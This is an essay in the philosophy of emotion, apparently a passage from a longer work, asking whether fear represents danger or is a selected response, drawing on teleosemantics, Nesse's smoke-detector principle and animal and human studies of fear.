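If fear does not represent danger, we need another explanation of why it fits danger. Deonna and Teroni (2015), in *Emotions as Attitudes*, start by distinguishing the content of a mental state from the attitude a person takes to it. One person may believe that it will rain, another may hope so and a third may fear so, which are different attitudes to the same content. On this view, a hiker who is afraid of a bear represents the bear, usually by seeing it, and fear is an attitude she takes to the bear rather than a further representation of it as dangerous.

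Defenders of this view model emotions on beliefs. A child's belief that it will rain is correct only if it is true, but the child can have that belief without having a concept of truth. Truth is the standard because of what believing is, not because the child represents anything as true. In the same way, danger could be the standard for fear even if fear doesn't represent anything as dangerous.

Deonna and Teroni also describe Maurice, who has heard Barbara's excellent joke a hundred times. He insists that it is very funny, but it no longer amuses him. They think he has the same joke in mind but a different attitude to it. The case is not decisive, since someone who thinks amusement represents things as funny can say that Maurice now only judges the joke to be funny.

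According to Deonna and Teroni, each type of emotion is a felt stance of the whole body. A person who is afraid of a dog feels their body getting ready to prevent an attack, whether by running, striking first or keeping still, and this stance is correct only if the dog is dangerous. An angry person feels ready to retaliate, and an ashamed person feels ready to shrink out of sight. Natural selection could easily have preserved such stances. Deonna and Teroni do not argue for this, because their question is how a person evaluates things, and they set aside theories like Prinz's that start from biological function.

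One objection is that a readiness to attack looks like an urge, and urges are satisfied or frustrated rather than correct or incorrect. Deonna and Teroni (2022), in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, reply that emotions respond to evidence in a way that brute urges do not. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who can't help turning on every radio near him, whether or not he sees any good in it. If hostility were like this urge, it would make no sense to call it incorrect. But people usually become angry in response to signs of an offence. Deonna and Teroni accept that their theory would be in trouble if research showed that hostility responded mostly to strategic considerations in some cultures, to moral ones in others and only rarely to offences.

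The problem with this reply is that if anger responds to signs of an offence, something must detect those signs before the anger starts. Deonna and Teroni accept that, on their account, emotions are reactions to values the person has already represented in some way. The hiker may therefore represent danger after all, but in the appraisal that comes before the fear. The appraisal would then be the better candidate for an indicator, and the fear would be a response to it.

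Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet, who think that emotions are perceptions of value, object to the attitude view's use of the word "correct". If a correct fear is one that corresponds to a danger, they argue, the attitude view is likely to become the same as their own. If a correct fear is one that a person has reason to feel, the presence of danger no longer determines which fears are correct. Deonna and Teroni agree that an emotion can be reasonable and still incorrect. They say that evidence matters only because sensitivity to it helps make anger or sadness the kind of attitude that can be correct.

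Müller (2017) argues in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes* that the attitude view fails to make sense of emotions as ways of becoming aware of value. This is a problem for anyone who wants emotions to reveal values, but it does not undermine the claim that fear is a selected response, because a response can be useful without making anyone aware of anything.

### Looking for a stand-in for danger

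On the attitude view, someone frightened of a dog represents it in a danger-related way, while on the rival view, the person represents it as dangerous. The difference can be hard to see, and Grzankowski thinks that the usual arguments don't settle which view is right. The comparison with belief, for instance, shows only that someone who fears a dog need not fear *that it is dangerous*. Fearing the dog could still consist in representing it as dangerous.

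He thinks that there is a real difference, however, and that experiments could reveal it. The gear that drives a watch's minute hand moves with the hand, its designer intended this, and it can fail if it comes loose. Yet it seems wrong to say that the gear's position represents the hand's position. (Prinz could agree, since the hand does not set off the gear.)

Desert ants, by contrast, keep a running total of their distance and direction from the nest while they look for food, which allows them to return in a nearly straight line. If an experimenter moves an ant, it goes to where the nest should be, finds nothing, and starts to search in wider and wider loops. It stops when it finds the nest, but not when it finds a pebble or a leaf. The nest cannot explain why the search begins, because the nest is somewhere else. Grzankowski concludes that the ant has something that stands in for home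 and guides its behaviour while home is absent.

If emotions represent values, there should be a similar stand-in for danger that different mental processes can use without a particular sight or sound triggering it. If the attitude view is right, fear is an operation on the representation of the dog, and there is no such item for other processes to use. Grzankowski doesn't predict which view the evidence will support or design an experiment on emotions, but he gives examples of the method. People who have just read "doctor" are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word, which suggests that the mind stores linked representations of the two. In a study of visual memory, interfering with people's information about where things were also made them lose track of which colours went with which orientations. This suggests that memory ties colour and orientation to places rather than to each other.

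This method would be hard to apply to fear. Suppose researchers found a state that represented danger and affected memory, attention and planning. The state might belong to the appraisal rather than to the fear, in which case Deonna and Teroni could accept it. To decide between the two views, an experiment would have to show that the state was part of the fear.

Grzankowski's standard is also stricter than the one for selected indicators. The ant's inner state stands in for a missing nest. Vasopressin guides the kidneys, but there is no evidence that it can stand in for concentrated blood when the blood is normal. Fear could therefore fail his test and still be a selected indicator.

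### Hutto's revision of Prinz

Other critics belong to a movement called enactivism, which treats the mind as the activity of a whole organism dealing with its surroundings. Radical enactivists deny that the most basic kinds of mental activity involve representations. In *Truly Enactive Emotion* (2012), Hutto applies this view to Prinz's theory but keeps much of the theory intact. He agrees that evolution has set us up to respond emotionally to things like danger and loss, and that our emotions are directed at them. But he denies that this gives emotions a content that could be true or false. He calls the result "teleosemiotics", meaning teleosemantics without semantic content.

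Hutto's main reason is that theories like Prinz's describe the wrong function. They describe states that certain things reliably cause, that lead to certain reactions, and that exist because they had these causes and effects in the past. Hutto thinks such a state has the function of guiding reactions. To be a representation, it would need the function of informing the rest of the system that things are a certain way. His distinction is very close to the one between a selected response and a selected indicator.

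Hutto's version also avoids an objection from Matthew Ratcliffe, who complained that on teleosemantic theories the widening of a pupil would be about dim light. Hutto can say that the pupil responds to dim light without representing it. (Millikan can avoid the objection too, if no consumer uses the pupil's width as a guide.)

Hutto does not show that emotions only guide reactions. His doubts are about teleosemantics in general, not about how fear works. If Dannie's panic led her to search the house, it would seem to inform the rest of her that something may be wrong. But Hutto accepts that people have more sophisticated abilities that do involve content, so he could say that the content comes from what Dannie thinks about her fear.

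### Prinz's change of mind

In their chapter *An Enactivist Theory of Emotional Content* (2017), Prinz and Daniel Shargel rejected the theory of content behind Prinz's earlier comparison of emotions to a radar detector's beep. According to Brian Ballard's *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, they object that such theories make mental states "no more than arbitrary symbols". If fear represents danger only because it carries information about danger, the racing heart it involves is irrelevant to what it represents, and a state with no connection to the body could have represented danger just as well.

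Prinz's 2004 thought experiment relied on this possibility. By 2017 he thought a theory of emotional content should give the body a more important role.

Prinz gives up the first premise of his earlier argument, at least as an explanation of what emotions are about. That premise was that a state represents whatever reliably causes it and whatever it has the function of detecting. He still thinks that emotions are embodied, and unlike Hutto he still looks for a theory of their content. The objection does not count against his other premises. Danger may still reliably cause fear, and selection may still have preserved fear because it detected danger. But without the first premise, it does not follow that fear represents danger.

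Ballard thinks that Shargel and Prinz run together two different complaints. We could represent danger without any bodily change, but we already do that whenever we calmly believe that something is dangerous. A link can also be contingent without being arbitrary. The word "quack" might have meant something else, but it suits the sound ducks make. Similarly, a racing heart suits danger because it prepares people to run, and Prinz could have said this without changing his theory of content.

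Ballard's own worry is about feelings. He imagines a creature that admires mountains, photographs them and judges them beautiful, but whose experience of beauty feels the way disgust feels to us. He thinks something about this creature would be deeply mismatched, even though it behaves appropriately, and that Prinz's 2004 theory can't explain why. He suggests that feelings might resemble the values they represent, as maps resemble places, but admits he cannot yet say what the resemblance is. Schroeter and colleagues had already doubted a similar proposal by Michelle Montague, pointing out that grief may feel bad but is not nearly as bad as a friend's death.

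Neither form of the worry rules out that fear is a selected indicator. Artiga took arbitrariness to be a mark of signals, so an arbitrary link to danger would make a feeling more like an alarm than like saliva.

### Hufendiek's reply

Hufendiek, in *Embodied Emotions* (2016), agrees with the enactivists that emotions are reactions of the whole body, but insists that they are also representations. She points out that a blink meets all of Hutto's conditions. She thinks his theory therefore reduces fear to a crude reflex and cannot explain why fear is inappropriate when nothing is dangerous. The comparison with blinks is fair, but her conclusion doesn't follow, because a response can be inappropriate without representing anything, as Grzankowski's umbrella example shows.

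Her argument from the way emotions depend on one another is harder to answer. Suppose someone has left the only copy of a document on a public computer and is afraid it will be gone the next day. They will be relieved if it is still there and sad or angry if it is not. This pattern makes sense if the fear represented a possible loss. Hutto could say that the person's beliefs about the document explain the pattern, but he would then need to explain how emotions without content fit those beliefs so neatly.

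Hufendiek also points out that people can feel fear when they remember or imagine something, which suggests that fear can refer to an absent danger. Fear would then seem to be the stand-in that Grzankowski is looking for. But people's mouths also water when they imagine food. In both cases, the imagining could stand in for the absent thing, and the body could simply respond to the imagining.

Another enactivist, Giovanna Colombetti, holds that organisms bring danger into being through their dealings with the world rather than detecting it. Hufendiek objects that if danger depended on our responses in this way, it could not have caused those responses to evolve. Predators must have been bad for our ancestors before any of our ancestors felt fear. This seems right, and it means that anyone who thinks selection preserved fear because of danger has to treat danger as existing independently of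 fear. Most of the critics can do so without accepting that fear represents danger.

Hufendiek's own theory is that emotions are "action-oriented" representations. A squirrel sees a tree as something to climb, and what it sees depends on its body and its history with similar trees. It cannot think about whether the tree is climbable when it is away from the tree. Fear similarly represents a danger to be avoided, and anger a restriction to be fought. These representations are much like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states. Their function is to detect circumstances such as danger and react to them directly, and their vehicles are patterns of activity across the brain and body.

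Such patterns are not the separate, recombinable items that Schroeter and colleagues ask for, and Hufendiek does not claim they are. She defends a weaker kind of representation than the one they doubt. Both sides could therefore accept that fear is a bodily reaction whose function is to detect danger, and still disagree about whether fear can justify a belief that something is dangerous.

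## Whether a state that is usually wrong can be an indicator

Hufendiek and Prinz both think that fear has the function of detecting danger. Yet people fear house spiders, turbulence and noises in the night, and the harm they fear usually doesn't happen. Christine Tappolet, in *Emotion and Perception*, calls this an initial problem for Prinz. "More often than not, emotions misfire," she writes, because we fear many harmless things and get angry at many people who have done nothing offensive. If so, it seems odd to explain what fear represents by its reliable connection with danger.

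Tappolet gives no figures, but her claim is plausible enough in the case of fear. Her own view is that emotions make us directly aware of values when things go well, which can be true even if things don't often go well. This view avoids the objection, but it doesn't by itself explain why fear is about danger rather than something else.

### Catching danger and being right about it

Calling fear reliable could mean that people are usually afraid when there is danger, or that there is usually danger when people are afraid. Goffin uses this distinction, which comes from Peter Godfrey-Smith, to answer Tappolet. Godfrey-Smith named the two kinds of reliability after William James and Descartes. A "Jamesian" detector catches as many dangers as possible and tolerates false alarms, while a "Cartesian" one avoids false alarms and tolerates missing some dangers. An animal surrounded by predators does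 better with a Jamesian detector. An animal with plenty of water nearby, some of it foul, does better with a Cartesian detector of safe water, since it can try another pool.

Goffin thinks that fear and disgust always fall towards the Jamesian end, because missing a predator or a poison can be fatal. A spot of mould may put someone off all the food in a kitchen, but this does less harm than food poisoning. Goffin doesn't extend the defence to every emotion. Joy and melancholy don't seem to misfire as often, and it is less clear that missing their objects would be so harmful.

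Stephen Stich made the evolutionary point in 1990, in a passage that Goffin quotes. W. V. O. Quine had suggested that creatures with an inaccurate picture of the world would tend to die before they could reproduce. Stich replied that it is often better to be "safe (and wrong) than sorry", because an animal that infers danger from very slight evidence may leave more descendants than one that waits for stronger evidence, even though it will have more false beliefs.

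Prinz hardly needs this help, because his loose definition of reliable causation is already Jamesian. But this definition is too easy to satisfy. Someone who was afraid all the time would never miss a danger, but their fear would carry no information about danger. Goffin discusses a similar case and replies that feeling every emotion constantly would be too great a burden. That is true, but constant fear would be useless as a guide even if it were no burden. An indicator of danger has to occur more often when there is danger than when there isn't.

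Millikan doesn't require reliability in either sense, because on her theory a thing can have a function it rarely performs. Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, though almost none of them do. Fear could likewise have the function of occurring when there is danger, even if most fears were false alarms.

Goffin prefers Dretske's approach to Millikan's and, following Tyler Burge, objects that dealing successfully with danger is not the same as representing it accurately. But both approaches require that our ancestors were more likely to be afraid in danger than in safety. Otherwise, Dretske could not say that fear carried information about danger, and Millikan could not say that fear helped them because it occurred with danger. Tappolet's objection doesn't show that fear lacks this weaker correlation, and a simple model shows how useful it can be.

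### The smoke-detector principle

Smoke alarms give false alarms by design. Johnson (2013) explains that particles from burnt toast can closely resemble those from a house fire, so an alarm that detects every fire will also sometimes go off for burnt toast. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls the biological version of this idea the smoke-detector principle.

Suppose an animal hears a noise that may have come from a predator. If it flees, it loses *C* whether or not the predator is there, but is completely protected. If it stays, it loses nothing if there is no predator and *L* if there is. If the chance of a predator is *p*, the animal loses *pL* on average by staying. It therefore loses less by fleeing when *C* is less than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C/L*.

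*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives an example in which running from a lion burns 100 calories and being attacked does harm equivalent to 10,000. The animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. If it does, 99 percent of its flights from noises right at that threshold will be false alarms, but Nesse gives this figure for all its flights. The overall rate is lower because the animal also runs from roars, which are much better evidence of a lion than rustles are.

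The overall share of false alarms depends on how common danger is and how well the cues distinguish it. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse calculates this share for an animal that responds optimally. If missing a danger is ten times as harmful as fleeing and half of all cues come from real dangers, about 37 percent of the animal's responses will be false alarms. If missing a danger is a thousand times as harmful and only a tenth of cues come from real dangers, the share is 89 percent. Making danger twice as easy to tell from background noise lowers that only to 65 percent.

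### A worked example

Suppose that 1 percent of an animal's encounters are dangerous, that an attack costs it 20,000 and that running away costs 200. The animal takes fright and runs in 95 percent of dangerous encounters and 20 percent of safe ones. Over 10,000 encounters:

- It runs from 95 of the 100 dangers.
- It also runs in 1,980 of the 9,900 safe encounters.
- So 95 of its 2,075 fears, or about 4.6 percent, are correct.
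- The flights cost 415,000 and the five missed dangers cost 100,000, an average of 51.5 per encounter.

An animal that never ran would lose 20,000 in 1 percent of encounters, an average of 200 per encounter. One that always ran would also lose 200. An animal that ran at random, but as often as the frightened one, would lose an average of 41.5 to running and 158.5 to attacks it failed to avoid, which again totals 200. The frightened animal loses an average of 148.5 less per encounter than each of these three, entirely because its fear is correlated with danger.

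If we count calm as a judgement that there is no danger, an animal that was never afraid would be right in 99 percent of encounters, and the frightened animal in only 80 percent. Yet the fearless animal loses nearly four times as much. This supports Stich's claim that selection can favour the less accurate strategy. The errors themselves aren't useful, since every false alarm wastes 200, but an animal relying on ambiguous cues can't catch most dangers without making them.

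The example also suggests that how often fear must be right to be worth heeding depends on the stakes. The chance of danger is 4.6 percent when the animal is afraid and about 0.06 percent when it is calm. The threshold for running, *C/L*, is 1 percent, which lies between them, so the animal does best to run when afraid and stay when calm. If the loss from an attack were only 2,000, the threshold would be 10 percent and the animal would do better to ignore its fear. If the loss were a million, it should run even when calm.

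Nesse's formula treats each encounter as a single decision. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) instead models an animal that has to build up food reserves before it can breed. Running uses up reserves, so the animal must feed later, when predators may be about again. The best strategy was to be *less* ready to run when predators were more common, because running every time would use up too much of the animal's reserves. When the model included a risk of dying from other causes, the best readiness to run first rose and then fell as predators became more common. These results change how many false alarms we should expect, but they still depend on a correlation between signals and predators. The animal runs from stronger signals because predators tend to produce them.

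A more serious limitation is the lack of measurements. Nesse could find no data on how far the cues of danger and safety overlap for any biological defence, and he thinks the harm from failing to flee is hard to estimate. If we assumed that harm was large enough, almost any number of false alarms would look sensible. The principle therefore shows that a state which is usually wrong could still have been selected for its connection with danger, but it is not evidence that human fear is set at or near the best level.

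### A reaction or a signal

This model treats being afraid and running away as a single event, so we can't use it to determine whether one part of the animal uses fear as a guide. Nesse applies the same reasoning to vomiting and coughing, and it would also apply to salivation, since being ready for food that may not arrive is worth a little saliva. The model supports selection for a reaction that depends on the circumstances, but not yet for a signal that another part of the animal uses.

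To see what a reader would add, suppose that fear makes the animal stop and look again instead of running straight away. Looking costs 10, and on the second look the animal recognises every real predator and dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms. It now runs 293 times in 10,000 encounters instead of 2,075, and its average cost falls from 51.5 to about 18. Although its fear is still correct only 4.6 percent of the time, and so is a poor reason to conclude that there is a predator, it is a very good reason to check.

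Goffin describes a similar case in people. John, alone in a cabin in the woods, hears a sound he can't identify and lies awake all night, terrified. Ruth hears the same sound in the same situation, decides she has no good evidence of anything, and sleeps well. Ruth seems to have done better, which seems to count against the idea that being scared is beneficial. Goffin replies that the best sequence is a quick fright followed by a more careful assessment, as when someone startled by a snake in a 3D film remembers it is only a film.

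If John's fright prompts him to work out what made the sound, then some part of him is using the fright as a guide. But the sound could have prompted both the fright and the thinking, and the thinking then merely overrode the fright. To tell which is true, we would need to know whether people check less when the same sound doesn't frighten them.

A reader of this kind would also make emotions better evidence than their error rate suggests. The philosopher James Hutton argues that a person can form ethical beliefs reliably even if their emotions are unreliable. On his account, someone who drops a belief whenever they find a defeater, meaning a reason to distrust the emotion on that occasion, may end up with mostly true beliefs even if most of the emotions they started from were wrong. This depends on how often they find defeaters when the emotion is wrong, and Ruth and John had very little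 information.

### Danger or possible danger

Another reply to Tappolet is that fear represents only possible danger. Jack's fear of the noise in the jungle would then be accurate, because the noise might have been a predator. Goffin rejects this with the case of Clara, a scientist who accidentally drinks a lethal dose of a poison she has made. Clara is afraid, and she knows that the poison will kill her and that nothing can be done, so her fear isn't about a mere possibility.

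The case doesn't settle much, because certain danger could count as the highest degree of possible danger. Goffin accepts this but says Jack's fear would still be a false alarm, since it would represent the danger as far more likely than it was.

The number of errors depends on what we take fear to represent. In the worked example, if fear represents that a predator is present, 95 of the 2,075 fears are correct. If it represents that there *might* be a predator, all 2,075 are correct, but fear in any other encounter would be too, because there is always some risk. Fear could then almost never be wrong, and it would be no more of an alarm than a bruise is. If fear represents that a predator is *probably* present, all 2,075 are wrong, including the 95 in which a predator is present, because the chance of a predator was only 4.6 percent each time.

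A more attractive option is that fear represents a risk high enough to be worth running from. All 2,075 fears would then be correct, because a 4.6 percent risk is above the 1 percent threshold, but fear could still be wrong if it was set off by something that didn't raise the risk. But this risk is relative to the animal's evidence. There was no leopard behind Jack's branch, so there was a risk only in the sense that, for all he could tell, a leopard might have been there. His fear would be correct simply because it was reasonable, and we could no longer distinguish reasonable fears from correct ones.

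Millikan's method supports treating the state as an indicator of actual danger, because running helped only when there was a predator. Someone could object that selection favoured a general policy of running at certain levels of risk, and that the policy helped because the risk was above the threshold. Both descriptions fit the same history, and we can't use the arithmetic to decide between them.

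The word "danger" is also less precise than it looks in the model. A venomous snake is dangerous even if it slides away. In *Reasons for Fear*, Díaz and Tappolet mention being dangerous, threatening, harmful and fearsome as candidates for what makes fear correct. A hiker's fear of that snake is correct if fear is about what could easily do harm, but incorrect if it is about harm that is actually coming. So some apparent misfires may not be misfires, although fear of a harmless house spider is a mistake on either reading.

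### Normal errors, safer surroundings and disorders

Nesse (2006), in *Darwinian medicine and mental disorders*, lists new environments and useful but unpleasant defences as separate reasons why natural selection has left people vulnerable to illness. False alarms can come from either, or from a mechanism that has broken down. The same model can represent all three, with an attack still costing 20,000 and a flight 200:

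| | Encounters that are dangerous | Afraid when in danger | Afraid when safe | Fears that are correct | Average cost | Cost of never running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 1% | 95% | 20% | 4.6% | 51.5 | 200 |
| Safer surroundings | 0.01% | 95% | 20% | 0.05% | 40.1 | 2 |
| Disorder | 1% | 95% | 95% | 1% | 200 | 200 |

In safer surroundings, only about one fear in two thousand is correct, a far lower rate than in the disorder, even though nothing in the animal is malfunctioning. We therefore can't tell from the number of false alarms whether someone's fear is malfunctioning. We would have to know whether their fear still distinguishes danger from safety, and how much danger there was where the mechanism evolved.

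Snake phobias in cities may be an example of this mismatch. Nesse points out that people who live among snakes learn which ones are harmless, whereas many city dwellers never get the chance. He also describes a mismatch in the kidneys. When the heart fails to pump enough blood, the drop in pressure makes the kidneys retain fluid, which makes the heart failure worse. In the past, low pressure nearly always meant dehydration, so retaining fluid was the right response.

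Panic disorder is harder to classify. After a narrow escape from a predator, it makes sense to become more easily frightened, because predators are evidently nearby. Nesse suggests that people respond to a panic attack as if it had been such an escape. The attack makes them easier to frighten, which leads to more attacks, and some end up afraid to leave the house. Each step could be a normal adjustment, but the result is a disorder. He thinks drugs that block the attacks may also let people's threshold for fear rise again, in addition to relieving the symptoms.

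On a selected-effects theory, a fear without danger can be mistaken in the same sense in all three cases, because its function comes from past selection. In the safer surroundings, though, running away does twenty times as much harm as never running, so selection would begin to act against the fear. If only recent selection determines function, the fear would eventually lose its function, as the emu's wings lost theirs, and could then no longer give a false alarm.

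## Evidence on particular emotions

Nesse's arithmetic shows that selection could have preserved a fear that is usually a false alarm. The evidence from animals and people that selection actually preserved an emotion is fairly good for fear and much thinner for other emotions, including shame and grief.

### What counts as evidence of selection

The most direct evidence comes from heritable differences that affect survival. If timid fish outlive bold ones when predators are present, and timid parents have timid young, then selection favours timid fish. But timid fish may also differ in size, speed or general activity, and one of those differences could explain their survival. In Sober's terms, there would then be selection of timid fish without selection for timidity.

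Biologists also look for a fit between the details of a response and the problem it might solve. In *Fear and Fitness*, Marks and Nesse (1994) point out that people tend to freeze at heights, where running would be dangerous. The sight of blood makes some people faint, which may reduce bleeding and, like playing dead, discourage an attacker. But a theorist can find a use for almost any detail. Marks and Nesse suggest that sweat helps a frightened person by cooling the body and making it slippery. Nesse, in *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, treats sweating during a public talk as an unhelpful leftover of the same response. Both claims may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if its supporters count the useful details as evidence and explain away the useless ones.

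Another approach is to see what happens when the problem an emotion may address goes away. Wariness takes time and energy, so if predators are the reason for it, it should fade in places that have none. But such places usually differ in other ways, and animals may simply learn that nothing there will hurt them.

People also infer that grief has a function from how miserable it is, much as Kluger inferred that fever has one from how much energy it uses. Neither inference is secure, because a side effect can persist even when it is harmful.

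In their 1979 paper on spandrels, Gould and Lewontin warned that biologists too often stop once they have a plausible story about what a trait is for. One of their examples concerns something like jealousy in bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards the model and their mates the first time, and much less so later. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male most before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply recognised the dummy, and asked why nobody had shown it to a male for the first time after laying. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, the males were never aggressive towards their mates.

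Writers on emotion have not always heeded this warning. Marks and Nesse admitted in 1994 that little research had shown any advantage of anxiety. In a 2022 chapter, Nesse stated flatly that emotions exist only because they gave selective advantages, but conceded that no data relate people's degree of anxiety to their fitness in ancestral environments.

### Guppies and a predator

Lee Dugatkin published the best-known experiment on timidity and survival in 1992. He sorted guppies into bold, ordinary and timid according to how readily they swam up to inspect a predatory fish, then left them in groups of six in a tank with a predator. After 60 hours, 40 percent of the timid fish, 15 percent of the ordinary ones and none of the bold ones were alive.

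The timid fish may not have been the frightened ones. Guppies approach a predator partly to learn about it, such as whether it is likely to hunt. Budaev (2003), in *Habituation of predator inspection*, found that inspection correlated with a tendency to explore but not with fear, so Dugatkin may have been measuring something closer to curiosity.

A later experiment also found the opposite. In *Behavioral types as predictors of survival in Trinidadian guppies*, Smith and Blumstein (2010) scored 60 males on their activity in an empty tank, their boldness towards a model predator and their interest in a bright pink soap dish. They then put the males, six at a time, in a tank with a live cichlid. The more active, bold and exploratory fish survived longer, and each step up the combined scale lowered the risk by about 12 percent. The reduction was 22 percent with one of the three cichlids used,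 about 2 percent with another, and undetectable with the third. The effect of boldness alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Smith and Blumstein suggest that bold fish may be in better condition, and that predators may take boldness as a sign that a fish will be hard to catch.

Together these experiments suggest that behaviour around predators affects how long a guppy lives. They don't show that fear is what helps.

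### Lizards on islands

*Predator-driven natural selection on risk-taking behavior in anole lizards* (Lapiedra, Schoener and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that gives better evidence. The researchers studied brown anoles, small lizards that feed mostly on the ground. They showed each anole a larger, predatory lizard behind clear plastic, then timed how long the anole stayed exposed on the ground after leaving its refuge. They released 274 anoles on eight small islands in the Bahamas and, a week later, added the predator to four of the islands, chosen at random.

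Four months later, on the islands with predators, the females that had spent less time exposed were more likely to be alive. Time exposed explained 22.5 percent of the variation in their mortality, more than twice as much as body size did. On the islands without predators, time exposed had no significant effect, and the females that had started exploring soonest were more likely to survive. Neither behaviour predicted survival in males.

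The comparison between islands bears on whether caution helped only because of danger. Keeping off the ground means less food for an anole, and females on the predator islands ended up in poorer condition. Caution seems to have helped only where there were predators, as one would expect of either a selected response or a selected indicator. A by-product could show the same pattern only if some other trait of the cautious females saved them.

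Lapiedra and colleagues did not test whether anoles inherit their caution, but Lapiedra said in *Study suggests natural selection could have influence on lizards' 'personalities'* (2018) that the team was collecting genetic samples from the young to find out. There is good evidence from other species that fearfulness is heritable. *Influences of environmental variation on the bold-shy continuum* (Singer, 2018) notes that captive and domesticated animals repeatedly turn out less fearful than wild ones. In 1959, Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from only the tamest animals, and after several generations some of the foxes were seeking people out. Marks and Nesse cite a study of 2,163 pairs of female twins that found genetic influences on phobias in general and further ones on particular phobias.

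The obvious next step would be to let predators do the selecting and then test the offspring for fear. A team at Wageningen University has done the first part. According to Nature Today's *Not the strongest, but the best-adapted guppy survives* (2025), each generation consisted of 180 guppies in a tank with a pike cichlid and 32 more behind a transparent barrier, and only the survivors bred. Body shape and reproduction changed within three generations. The team's paper, *Artificial selection for adult predation survival affects life history and morphology* (2025), adds that several classic traits that biologists associate with predators did not seem to change. The experiment did not test fear directly, but it shows that plausible stories about predators can be unreliable. *Maintenance of behavioral variation under predation risk* (2024) found that predators maintained or increased the differences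 in behaviour among guppies, whereas selection for a single best level of boldness would normally narrow them.

### Where the predators are missing

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk up to them. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, tested this in 66 kinds of lizard by comparing how close a slowly walking researcher could get before the lizard fled. Island lizards let the researcher get closer than mainland lizards did, and the distance was shorter on more remote islands. Among the island lizards, remoteness, body size and the researcher's walking speed accounted for about 65 percent of the variation. How closely the lizards were related explained very little, which counts against the idea that islands just happen to have lizards from tame families.

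Cooper and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since they had no direct measure of predation and only 25 of their lizards came from islands. They expect that the difference is genetic, but they did not study genes, and each generation might learn tameness afresh. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado (2012) partly address the lack of predation data. They compared lizard populations in the Balearic Islands and found that lizards fled from farther away where predation was heavier.

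Wariness fades faster in some cases than in others. Cooper and colleagues cite lizards that became tamer within 30 years of arriving on a safer island, and deer that still respond to a cat species that has been gone for thousands of years. A study of kangaroos and wallabies found no link between living on an island and how soon they fled. Still, the overall pattern in lizards is hard to explain if wariness is a by-product of something that island lizards need as much as mainland ones.

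### Snakes and flowers

Monkeys raised in laboratories will readily reach across a toy snake for a piece of banana. In experiments published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed such monkeys videos of other monkeys, edited so that the same display of fear seemed to be a reaction either to a snake or to flowers. The monkeys that watched learned to fear toy snakes but not flowers. They also learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

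Nesse describes earlier work by Mineka's group as showing that a single viewing is enough for monkeys to learn the fear, though in the 1989 study they watched across 12 sessions. When the reward was food, the monkeys learned to tell videos of flowers apart about as easily as videos of snakes, so their difficulty with flowers was specific to fear and not due to inattention.

This is good evidence of fit. Selection seems to have shaped what monkeys easily learn to fear, probably because fearing those things helped. As Nesse says, this requires only a connection that forms easily, not an inborn picture of a snake. The watching monkey also takes another monkey's fear as a guide to what is dangerous, as the hiker's companion did with the hiker's fear, but neither case shows that an animal's fear informs other parts of that same animal.

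### The patient SM

A woman known as SM has a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdala, a structure that helps to detect threats, on both sides of her brain. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house and showing her frightening films. Although she had always told them that she hated snakes and spiders, in the shop she held a snake for several minutes, repeatedly asked to touch the bigger and more dangerous ones, and said she was curious. Nothing in the haunted house or the films frightened her, but she did feel other emotions. Years earlier, she had walked past a park the day after a man held a knife to her throat there.

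SM knows that snakes can be dangerous, but this doesn't keep her away from them. That suggests fear helps keep people away from danger in a way that belief alone does not. But she is only one person, and her brain damage removes both the early detection of threats and everything that normally follows from it, so her case can't show which part of fear keeps people away from danger.

In a second experiment, in 2013, the same group asked SM and two other patients with similar damage to breathe air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. SM can therefore still feel fear, but a snake or a knife doesn't set it off. This gives a little support to the suspicion, raised against both Prinz and the attitude view, that the best candidate for an indicator is whatever detects the threat, and that fear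 is the response.

### Anxious people

Evidence from larger groups of people is mixed. Nettle and Bateson (2012) cite research in which people with unusually low anxiety had a higher long-term risk of death. William Lee and colleagues followed people born in Britain in 1946. Those whom teachers had rated as less anxious at 13 were more likely to die in an accident by 25, but less likely to die of other causes after that age. Most of those accidents involved dangers that our ancestors never met. Nesse also points out that anxiety varies enormously between people, which suggests that selection has not controlled its level very tightly.

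Very little research asks whether people use their own fear as a guide. Arnoud Arntz and colleagues came close in 1995, when they asked people to rate the danger in imagined scenes. Some scenes contained a real threat and some did not, and in some the person felt anxious. People with anxiety disorders rated a scene as more dangerous if it included anxiety, while people without such disorders went by the threat alone. So at least some people with anxiety disorders treat fear as evidence of danger. Healthy people may do so too when the facts are less clear, since these scenes already made clear whether there was a threat.

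### The frightened face

In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Darwin argued mainly that many expressions began as useful habits, though Marks and Nesse describe the book as emphasising communication. A startled person, for example, opens their eyes wide in order to see, and after many generations the movement comes automatically, even when it is no use. Darwin believed that offspring could inherit their parents' habits, which biologists no longer accept, and he found no reason to think that any muscle had developed purely for the sake of expression. On this view, a frightened face is largely left over from such habits and doesn't exist in order to communicate, although other people may learn a great deal from it.

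Joshua Susskind and colleagues tested in 2008 whether the facial movements of fear and disgust were still useful. When volunteers posed a fearful face, they could see more at the edges of their vision, moved their eyes faster between targets and drew in more air through the nose. Posing disgust had roughly the opposite effects. Daniel Lee, Susskind and Adam Anderson (2013) found that widened eyes helped people identify objects in the periphery and helped others see which way they were looking. A 2014 study found that wide eyes are better for detecting faint things and narrowed eyes for making out detail.

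These findings fit Darwin's idea about the origin of the expression better than his idea that it is no longer useful. However, the volunteers were posing fear rather than feeling it, and nobody has shown that the extra vision improves survival. If selection preserved wide eyes because they improve vision, they are a selected response, since they help the individual directly, as a closed eyelid does.

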